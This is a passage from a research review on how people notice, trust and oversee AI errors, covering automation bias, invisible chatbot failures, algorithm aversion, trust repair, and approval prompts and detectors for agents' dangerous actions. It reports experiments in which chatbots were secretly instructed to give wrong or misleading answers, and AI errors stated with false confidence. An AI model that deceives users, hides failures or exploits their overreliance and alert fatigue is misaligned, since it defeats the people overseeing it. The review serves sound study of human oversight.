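- Matzen and colleagues (2024) found that people had more trouble spotting a target that the AI had missed than an object it had wrongly flagged. A missing shop may likewise be harder to notice than an extra one.
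- Gaube and colleagues (2021) found that radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but relied on it anyway. Low trust doesn't guarantee careful checking.
- Kupfer and colleagues (2023) found that people checked an AI's recommendations of job candidates more thoroughly after learning that it could make mistakes. Stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect.

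Not every study found a general bias towards automation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people to make employment decisions about teachers with an algorithm's advice. Participants followed the advice selectively, when it fitted a stereotype. They were more inclined to end a teacher's contract over a low score if the teacher's name sounded Moroccan than if it sounded Dutch. Two other studies in the review also found no automation bias and put more weight on people's tendency to favor what they already believe.

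If that explanation is right, silent errors are most likely to survive when the wrong result looks like what people expect. If sales were about $437,000 last month, the manager would probably query a total of $43,700 but would have no reason to query one of $437,000.

The review can't show how common automation bias is. Romeo and Conti searched for studies that mentioned automation bias, overreliance or cognitive bias, and researchers who look for a bias tend to design experiments that can reveal it. Dratsch and colleagues, for instance, needed many wrong suggestions to measure their effect, and a hospital wouldn't keep a system that was wrong so often.

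### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from using a tool for part of a problem, such as working out what to multiply and then using a calculator, because someone who surrenders stops working on the problem altogether.

Shaw and Nave of the University of Pennsylvania ran three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. For example, a pen and a notebook cost $11 together, and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen. Many people first think the pen costs $1, but it costs 50 cents.

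Some participants had a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each question and could use it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It explained both confidently. In the first experiment, 238 people had the chatbot and 121 did not.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
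| Consulted the chatbot | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer after consulting it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |

The fall in accuracy from 45.8% without the chatbot to 31.5% with it is a better measure of the harm than the 80% rate at which people followed its wrong answers. People without the chatbot got more than half of the questions wrong, often presumably by giving the same tempting answer, so some of those who followed it would have made the mistake anyway.

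The chatbot also helped people slightly overall. Averaged over its right and wrong answers, those who had it got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 46% for those who didn't. If people kept using it the same way, it would have to be wrong about 64% of the time to leave them worse off. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible, but people deferred almost as readily when the chatbot was wrong.

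Participants' confidence fits the apparent-reliability calculation well. Those with the chatbot reported 77% confidence on average, compared with 65% for those without it. Chatbot users' confidence did not fall significantly as the chatbot gave more wrong answers. Nobody told participants which answers were wrong, so the errors gave them little reason to doubt themselves.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people became less willing to admit ignorance with AI advice, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

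Shaw and Nave ran two other experiments, one with time pressure and one with payment for correct answers and feedback after each question. People still did worse when the chatbot was wrong. Payment and feedback may have weakened this effect, which would be consistent with the calculation, since feedback makes silent errors visible. But participants got the two together, so it's unclear how much the feedback contributed.

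Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. Their trust may have been reasonable, because most people's experience of chatbots comes from products that nobody has secretly instructed to give wrong answers, and participants had only seven questions in which to discover that this one had been.

### Failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations

Researchers in a laboratory know which answers are wrong because they planted them. In ordinary use, someone has to find the failures before checking whether users noticed them. Potts and Sudhof tried to do this in March 2026 with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people shared in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. They had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, label the failures in a random sample of 100,000 English conversations from April 2023 to May 2024.

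About 63% of the conversations contained some kind of failure. Of these 62,557 conversations:

- 79% had only invisible failures, with no overt reaction from the user;
- 12% had only visible failures, which in this study means that the user complained, corrected the AI or otherwise reacted;
- 9% were mixed, because the user reacted to one failure but not to another.

Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible failures into eight patterns, which they call archetypes. Each of the three most common outnumbered all the visible failures:

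- **The walkaway.** The conversation stops before the user has what they need, and the user doesn't say why.
- **The silent mismatch.** The AI gives a plausible answer to a different question. The manager might ask for sales, meaning money received, and get the value of orders placed.
- **The confidence trap.** The AI states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it, as the manager would if she believed an invented figure for the twelfth shop.

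Other patterns develop over a longer exchange. The AI may drift from the user's goal, contradict itself without flagging it, fix only part of a problem, or keep producing much the same output after the user has corrected it.

Some users notice a failure and say nothing, so the 79% is not the share of failures that people miss. Potts and Sudhof suggest that walkaways are so common because failures often lead people to abandon the conversation. If so, many of those people knew something had gone wrong.

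Short conversations make this problem worse. In 63% of conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to react to the answer within the conversation. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. Judging by Potts and Sudhof's own data, one-message conversations still seem to account for most of the invisible failures, although they use the 50% figure to argue the opposite. If every failure in a one-message conversation was invisible, along with half of those in longer ones, then about 36,000 of the 49,368 invisible failures, or nearly three-quarters, came from one-message conversations. The share would still be just over half at the lower failure rate they report for a smaller sample of one-message conversations.

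The difference matters for the retail manager because the calculation at the start of this section took its 12% from the visible share in this study. If she noticed 50% of errors instead, the agent would appear to be exactly 95% reliable, and she would be about to start checking. The true share of errors that people notice could be higher or lower than either figure, since no one asked the users.

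#### Newer models and AI graders

The conversations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old models, so Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer the requests from 2,000 one-message conversations: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The newer models failed in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with 41.7% for the original answers, but the same three patterns remained the most common.

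Most of the remaining failures were still invisible by the study's definition, but this was almost inevitable because the people who wrote the requests never saw the new answers and so could not react to them. The test is good evidence that models fail less often than they used to, but it does not measure whether people notice the failures.

Even the drop in failures depends on the graders. Opus 4.6 made the final judgments, using signals it had identified with Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all three were also among the models tested. A model that gets a fact wrong in an answer may also miss that mistake when grading, so the true failure rate could be higher.

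Potts and Sudhof measured how well two of the models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed about whether a conversation had failed and whether the failure was visible. When each worked directly from the conversations, they agreed 86% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.62. Potts and Sudhof then gave both models a short report of the signals in each conversation, such as a factual error or a frustrated user, instead of the conversation itself. Agreement rose to 94% and kappa to 0.84.

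The improvement is less impressive than it looks because both models were now reading the same report, so both would miss any error the report left out. They agreed much less about some of the signals used in the report, with a kappa of 0.49 for factual errors and 0.46 for false confidence. Agreement between AI models also doesn't mean that people who know the subject would agree with them. Potts and Sudhof read many conversations to develop their categories, but they point out that checking a single conversation thoroughly can take extensive research.

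Comparisons between subjects may be more trustworthy than the totals, since the same graders judged every subject. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users are often experts and broken code tends to produce obvious errors, and silent mismatches with creative writing. This supports the earlier suspicion that programmers' experience with agents is a poor guide to other fields.

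### Why skilled users report more failures

In *A paradox of AI fluency* (April 2026), Potts and Sudhof asked whether people who are good at using AI catch more of its failures. They sampled about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 and removed two large groups of near-identical ones, which left 20,969. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the user's fluency in each conversation as minimal, low, moderate or high.

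The most fluent users had failures in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent. But 59% of the most fluent users' failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least fluent. Potts and Sudhof call this a paradox and explain that fluent users question answers and refine their requests, which makes their failures visible, while the least fluent users tend to accept the answers they get.

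Converting the percentages into conversations gives a less flattering picture of the experts:

| In every 100 conversations | Least fluent users | Most fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Visible failures only | 3 | 38 |
| Invisible failures only | 21 | 14 |
| Both kinds | Fewer than 1 | 12 |
| No failure | 76 | 36 |

The most fluent users reacted to failures in about 50 out of 100 conversations, compared with three or four for the least fluent. They caught a much larger share of the failures they met, but they met so many more that they still let at least one pass without a reaction in slightly more conversations (26 out of 100, compared with 21).

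Part of the reason is that they tried harder tasks, which averaged 3.1 on a five-point scale of complexity, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent users. In the raw figures, the least fluent users succeeded about twice as often. But when Potts and Sudhof adjusted statistically for complexity, the number of messages and the subject, greater fluency went with both more success and more visible failures.

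The study's measure of fluency overlaps with its measure of visibility. A user counts as more fluent partly for questioning the AI's output and asking for improvements, and a failure counts as visible if the user corrects the AI or complains. The same message, such as "that total leaves out a shop", can raise both scores. This made some connection between them inevitable, and the statistical adjustments can't remove it.

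Cause and effect could also run the other way, with failures making users look more fluent. Suppose the manager asks for a total and gets the right one. She says nothing more, so the rater sees a passive user. The next day she gets an obviously wrong total, argues with the AI for ten minutes and looks like an expert. Her skill is the same on both days, but the failure gave her a reason to show it. This would help explain why conversations with the most fluent users contained so many failures. It could happen often, because Sonnet rated each conversation separately and did not follow individuals over time.

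Skill probably helps people catch errors. Someone who knows that an AI can leave out a file without mentioning it knows better where to look, and someone who asks follow-up questions gives the AI more chances to contradict itself. But we can't tell from the study how much of the gap between 59% and 12% comes from skill.

Potts and Sudhof recommend that designers build products that encourage deep engagement instead of "friction-free experiences", and they accept that this may make users less satisfied in the moment. To test this advice, a company could randomly assign some users to a version that invites them to question each answer, then have experts check the finished work of both groups. Counting complaints wouldn't be enough, because people invited to object will object more often whether or not they catch more errors. The meal-planning experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which checked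 people's answers, found less overreliance but no gain in overall accuracy.

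## What visible failures do to trust

People who see a system fail usually trust it less, but their new level of trust may match the system's actual reliability better or worse than before. The best-known experiments seem at first to show an overreaction. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had seen a statistical model make mistakes were less willing to use it, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

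In their first study, 361 people played a business school's admissions officer and forecast how past students had ranked among their classmates. A model made the same forecasts from the same information. First, one group saw 15 of the model's forecasts beside the students' actual results, and another made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the actual results. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual rank earned $1.

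The model would have earned $1.78 on average and the participants $1.38, so about 18% of its forecasts and 14% of theirs were close enough to earn money. The choices below come from *An example data analysis*, which reproduced the study's results from the original data.

| What people had seen | Chose the model | Share of close forecasts they expected from the model | Share they expected from themselves |
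|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65% | 47% | 37% |
| Their own results | 63% | 48% | 27% |
| The model's results | 26% | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 23% | 37% | 32% |
| *Actual share* | – | *18%* | *14%* |

People who saw the model's results became far less likely to choose it, but their opinion of it became more accurate. They expected 28% of its forecasts to be close, compared with 47% among people who had seen no results. Their mistake was to overrate their own forecasts. Someone who expects 33% of her own forecasts and 28% of the model's to be close has a sensible reason to choose her own, although both estimates are too high.

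This explanation doesn't fit the people who saw both sets of results. On average, they still expected the model to do better, but only 23% chose it. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, especially if they had seen the model's results. So some of the aversion seems to have causes other than beliefs about accuracy. But participants gave these estimates after choosing and may have adjusted them to justify their choice.

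A larger study asked 1,036 people to rank US states by their number of departing airline passengers, a task on which the model made only about half as much error as they did. People who had seen nothing expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and those who had seen only its results expected 15. The true figure was six. Seeing the model's failures made this estimate more accurate but made estimates of its average error slightly less accurate, moving them from 5.1 ranks to 5.8 when the true average was 4.3.

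### When a fall in trust is an improvement

Suppose the retail manager believes that 99% of her agent's totals are right, when only 90% are. After seeing a wrong total, she lowers her estimate to 85%. She now trusts the agent too little, but her estimate is off by five points instead of nine. Any new estimate between 81% and 99% would be an improvement. If she drops to 60%, the failure has made her calibration much worse.

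Trust ratings taken before and after a failure can't distinguish these cases unless researchers also know how reliable the system is. In their survey of trust calibration, Wischnewski and colleagues therefore left out studies that raised or lowered trust without comparing it with the system's abilities, and kept 96 of more than 1,000 papers. None of the 96 reported a field study, so even the better evidence comes from laboratory and online experiments.

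Dietvorst and colleagues measured a fall in trust, but they also knew how accurate the model was and showed that people lost money by avoiding it. Many later studies of algorithm aversion recorded only what people thought of an error.

### Algorithm appreciation

Other experiments have found a preference for algorithms. In six experiments reported in *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included forecasting song popularity and romantic attraction. The preference weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

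These results conflict less than the names "aversion" and "appreciation" suggest. In the admissions study, 65% of people who had seen no forecasts chose the model. People turned against it only after seeing its errors. Logg and colleagues studied one-off decisions, which give people little chance to see an advisor fail.

Errors probably account for only part of the difference. Dietvorst and colleagues made people choose one forecaster for everything, while people taking advice can move their own estimate partway towards it. Self-regard also matters. In another of their studies, more people chose the model when the alternative was another participant than when it was themselves, though seeing the model's errors still made them less likely to choose it.

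Later studies have not always found that people avoid an algorithm after it makes an error. Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, had 87 people forecast river levels for flood protection over ten rounds. Everyone received the same advice, but half thought it came from an algorithm and half from a human expert. The first piece of advice was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting money. Right after this error, people did not turn away from the algorithm more than from the expert, and their use of the algorithm's advice then grew faster than their use of the expert's. The later advice was good, so this recovery was justified. But the sample was small, and the screen showed the advisor's average error over earlier periods, which may have reassured people that the first mistake was unusual.

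*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no aversion when people judged human and algorithmic answers to economic questions. By contrast, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that people at the US Military Academy and members of the public both rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, more often than they accepted wrong advice. The paper counts all these rejections as algorithm aversion. But people discount advice from other people too. Leffrang and colleagues note that in earlier experiments people typically moved only 30% to 35% of the way towards an advisor's estimate.

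Aversion may also depend on what people consider normal. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, described an admissions test in which either an officer or an algorithm failed to spot 16 of 30 students who would not graduate. People judged the algorithm more harshly if they had read that most colleges used human officers. The bias shrank, and on some measures disappeared, if they had read that most colleges used algorithms. This suggests that results from 2015 may exaggerate how harshly people judge AI now that more than a billion people use it. But participants rated an imaginary case, so the study can't show whether anyone's trust was too high or too low.

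### Reliance on AI assistants that people have seen fail

Recent chatbot experiments come closer to measuring calibration because they vary the AI's accuracy and check whether people's reliance changes with it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discuss five of them with an AI. In one experiment, with 420 students, the AI was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all four. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the AI always argued against a correct answer that the student felt very sure of.

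| Students who talked with the AI and then gave up their right answer | AI right four times | AI wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Students who could see the failures relied much less on the bad AI than on the good one. Those who couldn't see them relied on both about equally (38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance). This is what the calculation of apparent reliability in the previous section would predict.

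Visible success could also mislead students. Those who had seen the AI get four answers right were the most likely to accept its wrong answer on the fifth. Their trust was reasonable given its record, but a good record can't show when the first mistake will come.

Another experiment compared an AI with human advisors, and all participants learned the correct answers. Both kinds of advisor had been right either every time or half the time. When the AI disagreed with people on the last question, 90% of them switched to its answer if its record was perfect and 55% if it was mixed. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%. Errors therefore reduced trust in the AI far more than trust in the humans, as Dietvorst and colleagues would have expected. But in this case the larger drop was better calibrated, because people distinguished a reliable AI from an unreliable one and hardly did so with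 human advisors.

The AI also started with more trust to lose. On the first question where advisor and participant disagreed, the AI persuaded 83% of people, while the human advisors persuaded 50%. Even with a mixed record, the AI was about as persuasive as the humans.

People did not learn much about why the AI had failed. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues told the AI to mislead participants, but participants rated honest errors and instructions to mislead as about equally likely explanations. Similarly, a retail manager who sees a wrong total knows to trust the agent less, but not whether to stop using it for damaged files, for large shops or altogether.

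### Which visible failures hurt most

Confident errors should damage trust more than errors the system flagged as possible. Suppose the manager's agent attaches a confidence level to each total, and she thinks there is an even chance that these levels are reliable. If they are, one in 20 totals marked "95% sure" is wrong, as are two in five marked "60% sure". If they aren't, two in five totals are wrong at either level.

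A wrong total marked "95% sure" is then eight times as likely if the labels are meaningless. Her belief in them should fall from 50% to about 11%:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) ≈ 0.11

A wrong total marked "60% sure" is equally likely either way, so it gives her no reason to change her mind about the labels.

Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, found that confident wrong answers markedly reduced trust. As few as five answers with misleading confidence levels were enough to lower it over later interactions. When the confidence levels were unreliable for only one type of question, people lost trust for that type, which is a sign of good calibration. But the lasting distrust made people and the AI work together less effectively.

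That system gave simple recommendations, while current chatbots can argue for theirs. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people saw an AI get four answers wrong in a row. On the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, it still persuaded 61% of those it disagreed with. The researchers suggest that fluent argument may distract people from a bad record. They did not vary how confident the AI sounded, so the experiment can't show how much a flag would have helped. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) did vary the wording of answers in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, and the next section covers hedged answers.

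The timing of a failure matters partly because it affects the agent's success rate. If the agent makes its first error in its second report to the manager, it has been right 50% of the time, compared with 99% if the first error comes in the hundredth. She should usually react less to the later error, unless it follows a software update that may have changed how the agent works.

There is less evidence on whether people react this way. In the study by Nourani and colleagues described earlier, people who saw a system's weaknesses first underrated it. The river forecasters recovered from an early failure, but Leffrang and colleagues did not test a late one. Jones and colleagues found that people mostly began with high trust in the AI and lost it as errors appeared, rather than starting cautiously and building trust. An early visible failure may therefore help if it corrects trust that was too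 high.

An AI can also fail at a task people find easy and succeed at a much harder one. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected mistakes on easy tasks to do more harm. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams, including one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. People then bid for the chance to use the AI on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

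Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People bid 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier studies had found that people rated a system as less accurate when it failed at easy tasks. People who saw the easy errors here had slightly lower expectations of AI in general afterward, which hints at a similar effect.

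Anthis and colleagues measured reliance and did not judge whether the bids were right, but their payment rule allows a rough check. Someone who cared only about average winnings, and expected the AI to keep succeeding at the same rate, would bid 45 cents after one error, 35 after three and 25 after five. That person's bid would fall by 20 cents, but the actual average bid fell by only six. All three average bids were below those amounts, by 18 cents after one error and four after five, so people may have underrated the AI most when it was most reliable. But some may have bid low because they disliked taking risks or doubted their ability to write the AI's instructions, which they had to do themselves.

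### Letting people adjust the result

Some people will accept an imperfect algorithm if they can change its output a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) told people that a model for predicting students' test results was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use it when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles.

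In another study, people chose the model more often when they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered. The share choosing the model was 47% when they couldn't change the forecasts, 71% when they could adjust them by up to ten percentiles, and 68% when the limit was two. Those with the two-percentile limit changed forecasts by an average of only 1.3 percentiles. People who could make adjustments earned more, mainly because they were more willing to use the model. They also didn't lose confidence in the model after it erred.

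That is good only if the model is accurate. People's willingness to rely on the model grew much more than their ability to correct it, because a two-percentile adjustment can't fix a forecast that is off by 40. If the model had been less accurate than they were, the option to adjust its forecasts would presumably have increased overreliance. Similarly, an "edit" button on the manager's sales report might make her feel responsible for the total without helping her find the missing shop.

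### Apologies, explanations and promises

A system can try to repair trust after a failure has damaged it. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested this in *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), in which people worked with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes. After each mistake, the robot apologized, explained itself, promised to do better or denied responsibility. None of these responses fully restored people's ratings of the robot's trustworthiness after repeated mistakes. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denials worked worst.

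Esterwood and Robert treated restored trust as success, but people had good reason to trust the robot less. A promise to improve means little if the robot then makes the same mistake, and an apology that fully restored trust after a third mistake would have left people overtrusting the robot. The study's ratings measure how well each response repaired the relationship. To measure calibration, or whether people's trust matched the robot's reliability, the researchers would also have needed to ask people how often they expected the robot to fail and compare their answers with its actual failure rate.

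An explanation can help users calibrate their trust even if it doesn't raise trust overall. If the agent tells the manager that it can't read files from the old till system, she can check the shops that use it and stop worrying about the others, which she couldn't do if the agent only apologized and promised to be more careful.

People also care about whether a system can improve. In seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithms that have erred because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. Telling people that an algorithm could learn made them more willing to trust it. That claim corrects a false belief when the algorithm does learn, but a company could also make it about a product that doesn't, and it might raise trust just as much.

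Failures can make a machine more likeable. In *To Err Is Robot* (2017), Nicole Mirnig and colleagues had people answer a small humanoid robot's questions and follow its instructions to build things with Lego. People liked the robot better when it made mistakes than when it worked perfectly, and they did not rate it as significantly less intelligent. The researchers linked this to the pratfall effect, in which a competent person becomes more attractive after a blunder.

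The ratings covered how likeable, humanlike and intelligent the robot seemed, so they can't show whether trust rose along with liking or whether anyone would have relied on the robot when it mattered. A mistake in a Lego game is also low-stakes and rather funny. In the first chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues, where the AI's errors led people to wrong answers, liking and trust both fell, with people rating the AI that was always wrong as less likeable and less reliable than the one that was always right.

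### Admitting uncertainty beforehand

A system can also prepare people for failure by showing how uncertain its output is. Officials and journalists often fear that disclosing uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, in which people read figures on subjects such as unemployment with or without a statement of uncertainty.

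People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from verbal statements, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower, while numerical ranges reduced trust very little. These were ratings of trust, so they don't show whether disclosing uncertainty makes people's trust more accurate.

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc came closer to testing accuracy by studying decisions. In their 2012 paper, *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, people managed a company that had to decide each night whether to pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Some saw only a forecast of the lowest temperature, and others also saw how uncertain the forecast was.

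The second group made better decisions and trusted the forecast more. To see why, suppose that salting costs $1,000 and an icy road costs $6,000. It pays to salt whenever the chance of ice is more than one in six. The manager can't tell from a forecast of 34°F whether that chance is 5% or 30%. If the roads then freeze, the forecast looks wrong unless it also gave a 30% chance of ice.

When the forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only temperatures grew reluctant to act on them. People who also saw the uncertainty were less affected. Showing the uncertainty had also helped people act sensibly before the accuracy fell.

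Forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of past nights. An agent that marked every sales total "90% sure" would need a similar track record before the manager had reason to believe that percentage.

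## When people act on warnings, approval prompts and hedged answers

A warning prevents harm only if someone acts on it, and people have good reason to ignore warnings that are usually wrong. How seriously they should take a warning depends on its positive predictive value, the share of such warnings that point to a real problem.

Suppose a programmer's agent is about to take 1,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. If it asks her permission for every action, only 10 of the 1,000 prompts matter, so their positive predictive value is 1%. Now suppose that a detector screens the actions first, and she gets a prompt only when it flags one. It catches nine of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of the 990 safe ones, or about 10. She gets about 19 prompts, and nine of them matter:

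Positive predictive value = 9 / (9 + 9.9) ≈ 48%

In exchange, one dangerous action goes ahead without a prompt.

The positive predictive value also depends on how often the agent does something dangerous. If a better agent takes only one dangerous action in 1,000, the same detector will produce about 11 prompts per 1,000 actions, and only about one of them will flag a real danger. The positive predictive value then falls to 8%. Raising it back to about 48% would require a detector that wrongly flags only one safe action in 1,000. Warnings therefore need to become more precise as agents improve, or people will learn to dismiss them.

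### When an interruption is worth its cost

A simple rule is to interrupt the user when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

Here *p* is the chance that something is wrong, *c* is the chance that the user will catch it if asked, *L* is the loss she would avoid by catching it, and *k* is the loss from interrupting her. Suppose a dangerous action would take 100 minutes to repair and a prompt takes half a minute. If she catches half of the dangerous actions she is asked about, a prompt is worthwhile when *p* is above 1%. If she catches only 13.6%, as people did in an experiment described below, *p* has to be above about 3.7%.

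The rule explains why the detector is so useful. For the 1,000 actions in the first example:

| The agent asks about | Prompts | Time spent on prompts | Repair time saved if she catches 50% | Repair time saved if she catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,000 | 500 minutes | 500 minutes | 136 minutes |
| Flagged actions only | 19 | 9 minutes | 450 minutes | 122 minutes |

Asking about everything breaks even at best. The detector keeps 90% of the savings while cutting the number of prompts from 1,000 to 19, and the user would probably look harder at each one.

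The threshold changes a lot with the stakes and the type of signal. Assuming the retail manager catches half of the errors, the agent should ask before an action that could destroy data that would take 10,000 minutes to restore, even when the chance of trouble is 0.01%. A note takes much less of her time than a question, so a doubt too small to justify stopping her can still justify a note. If she can read a line about a missing shop in five seconds, and would lose 100 minutes by missing the problem, the note is worth adding when the chance of an error is above about 0.17%.

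The rule leaves out an important effect of needless prompts. Besides taking half a minute, each one may make her less careful with the next prompt, which lowers *c*.

It also treats each action separately, while an agent's errors tend to carry over into later steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modeled tasks with several steps, building on Eric Horvitz's work on single decisions. They first watched eight people deal with mistakes by agents such as Manus and ChatGPT Agent. When the result looked wrong, people usually checked each step from the beginning until they found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited for it to redo the rest.

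The model picks the checkpoints that minimize the expected total time. Every check takes time, but checking late leaves more steps to search and redo if something has gone wrong. In one example, the agent has a 70% chance of getting the second step right, 90% for the third, and 85% for each of the last two. Once the user has confirmed the first step, she should check after the second and third, then let the agent do the last two together.

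Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with checks at the times the model chose and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the model's checks. The extra checks shortened tasks by about 29% when the error came early but lengthened them by 4.5% when it came late.

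Six of the seven tasks each person supervised contained an error, so there were errors to find in the extra checks. With a more reliable agent, most of those checks would turn up no errors, and a single check at the end would look better. The model also assumes that people can always tell whether a result they check is right, but in the earlier sessions people failed to identify an error in five of 40 attempts.

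### False alarms and misses

False alarms take time to dismiss, and *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found that they can also change what people do when there is no alarm. In the study, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge. In half of the 30-second trials, the gauge went out of its safe range and the student had to press a key.

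Four groups of students each completed 80 trials, 40 of which contained a failure. One group had no help, and a second had an alarm that was always right. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also went off in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The fourth group's alarm never went off wrongly but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty alarms were therefore right 60% of the time, and the students using them knew which kind of error to expect.

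| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Alarm with false alarms | Alarm with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time when a real failure set off the alarm | 0.91 seconds (same trials, no alarm) | 0.41 seconds | 1.69 seconds | 0.37 seconds |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (*d′*; 0 is guessing) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

False alarms reduced compliance. Only 56% of the alarms were real, so students checked the gauge before responding. They agreed with the alarm in about a third of the trials where it was wrong.

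But false alarms also reduced reliance, which made less sense. This alarm never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the joystick until the alarm sounded. Instead, even before any alarm had sounded, they did worse at the joystick task than students with a perfect alarm. They were also worse at detecting failures than students with no alarm. Misses also reduced reliance but had no noticeable effect on compliance.

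One possible explanation is that false alarms are easier to notice, because a person knows at once that an alarm was false but may not notice a miss until much later, if ever. Wiczorek and colleagues tried to remove this difference in a search task by showing 60 students a red or green cue before each image, then telling them whether they had been right. In both conditions, 90% of the green cues were correct, but the students relied on them when 95% of the red cues were correct and not at all when only 75% were. So false alarms seem to damage reliance even when misses are just as noticeable.

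*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment in which 68 people monitored simulated drones with a collision warning system. The system's false alarms and misses were made equally noticeable, and they reduced trust by similar amounts. People complied less with the system that gave false alarms and relied less on the one that missed collisions.

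The two results may be compatible. Jackson and colleagues report which faulty system people relied on less, so false alarms could still have reduced reliance, though by less than misses did. In *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, a set of slides about the same study, Yamani (2025) writes that misses lowered reliance more than false alarms did, which suggests that both lowered it. Yamani also found that trust explained part of the effect on compliance but not the effect on reliance.

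Dixon and colleagues' findings don't justify accepting more misses to avoid false alarms. Their students learned after every trial whether they had responded correctly and knew that their alarm missed failures. They watched the gauge so closely that they overlooked only about 5% of the failures the alarm missed. The retail manager gets no such feedback, so a miss gives her no reason to watch more closely. The faulty aids in these experiments were also wrong far more often than most people would tolerate in a real product. Yamani calls error rates of around 30% unrealistically high.

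Besides obeying or ignoring a warning, people can check the information behind it. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined earlier studies and found that people more often acted on alarms without checking when a larger share of the alarms were correct (a higher positive predictive value). They checked the underlying information more often when the automation performed worse. In Schuler's own experiments, people did a second task at the same time, and some responded to the automation less accurately so that they could do better at the second task. Telling people how reliable the alarms were helped them adjust slightly faster. A designer could easily do the same for an agent by adding a line to each warning, such as "About half of these warnings turn out to be real."

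### Alert fatigue

In hospitals, alert fatigue means that clinicians respond to fewer alerts after receiving many of them. It can result from habituation, in which a person's response to a repeated signal weakens regardless of what the signal means. It can also result from learning, in which people correctly conclude that the alerts are seldom useful.

A hospital can't tell from the share of alerts its clinicians dismiss whether those alerts mattered. It would have to check patients' records. Similarly, the 97% approval rate in Claude Code isn't enough to tell whether reviewers were careful or tired.

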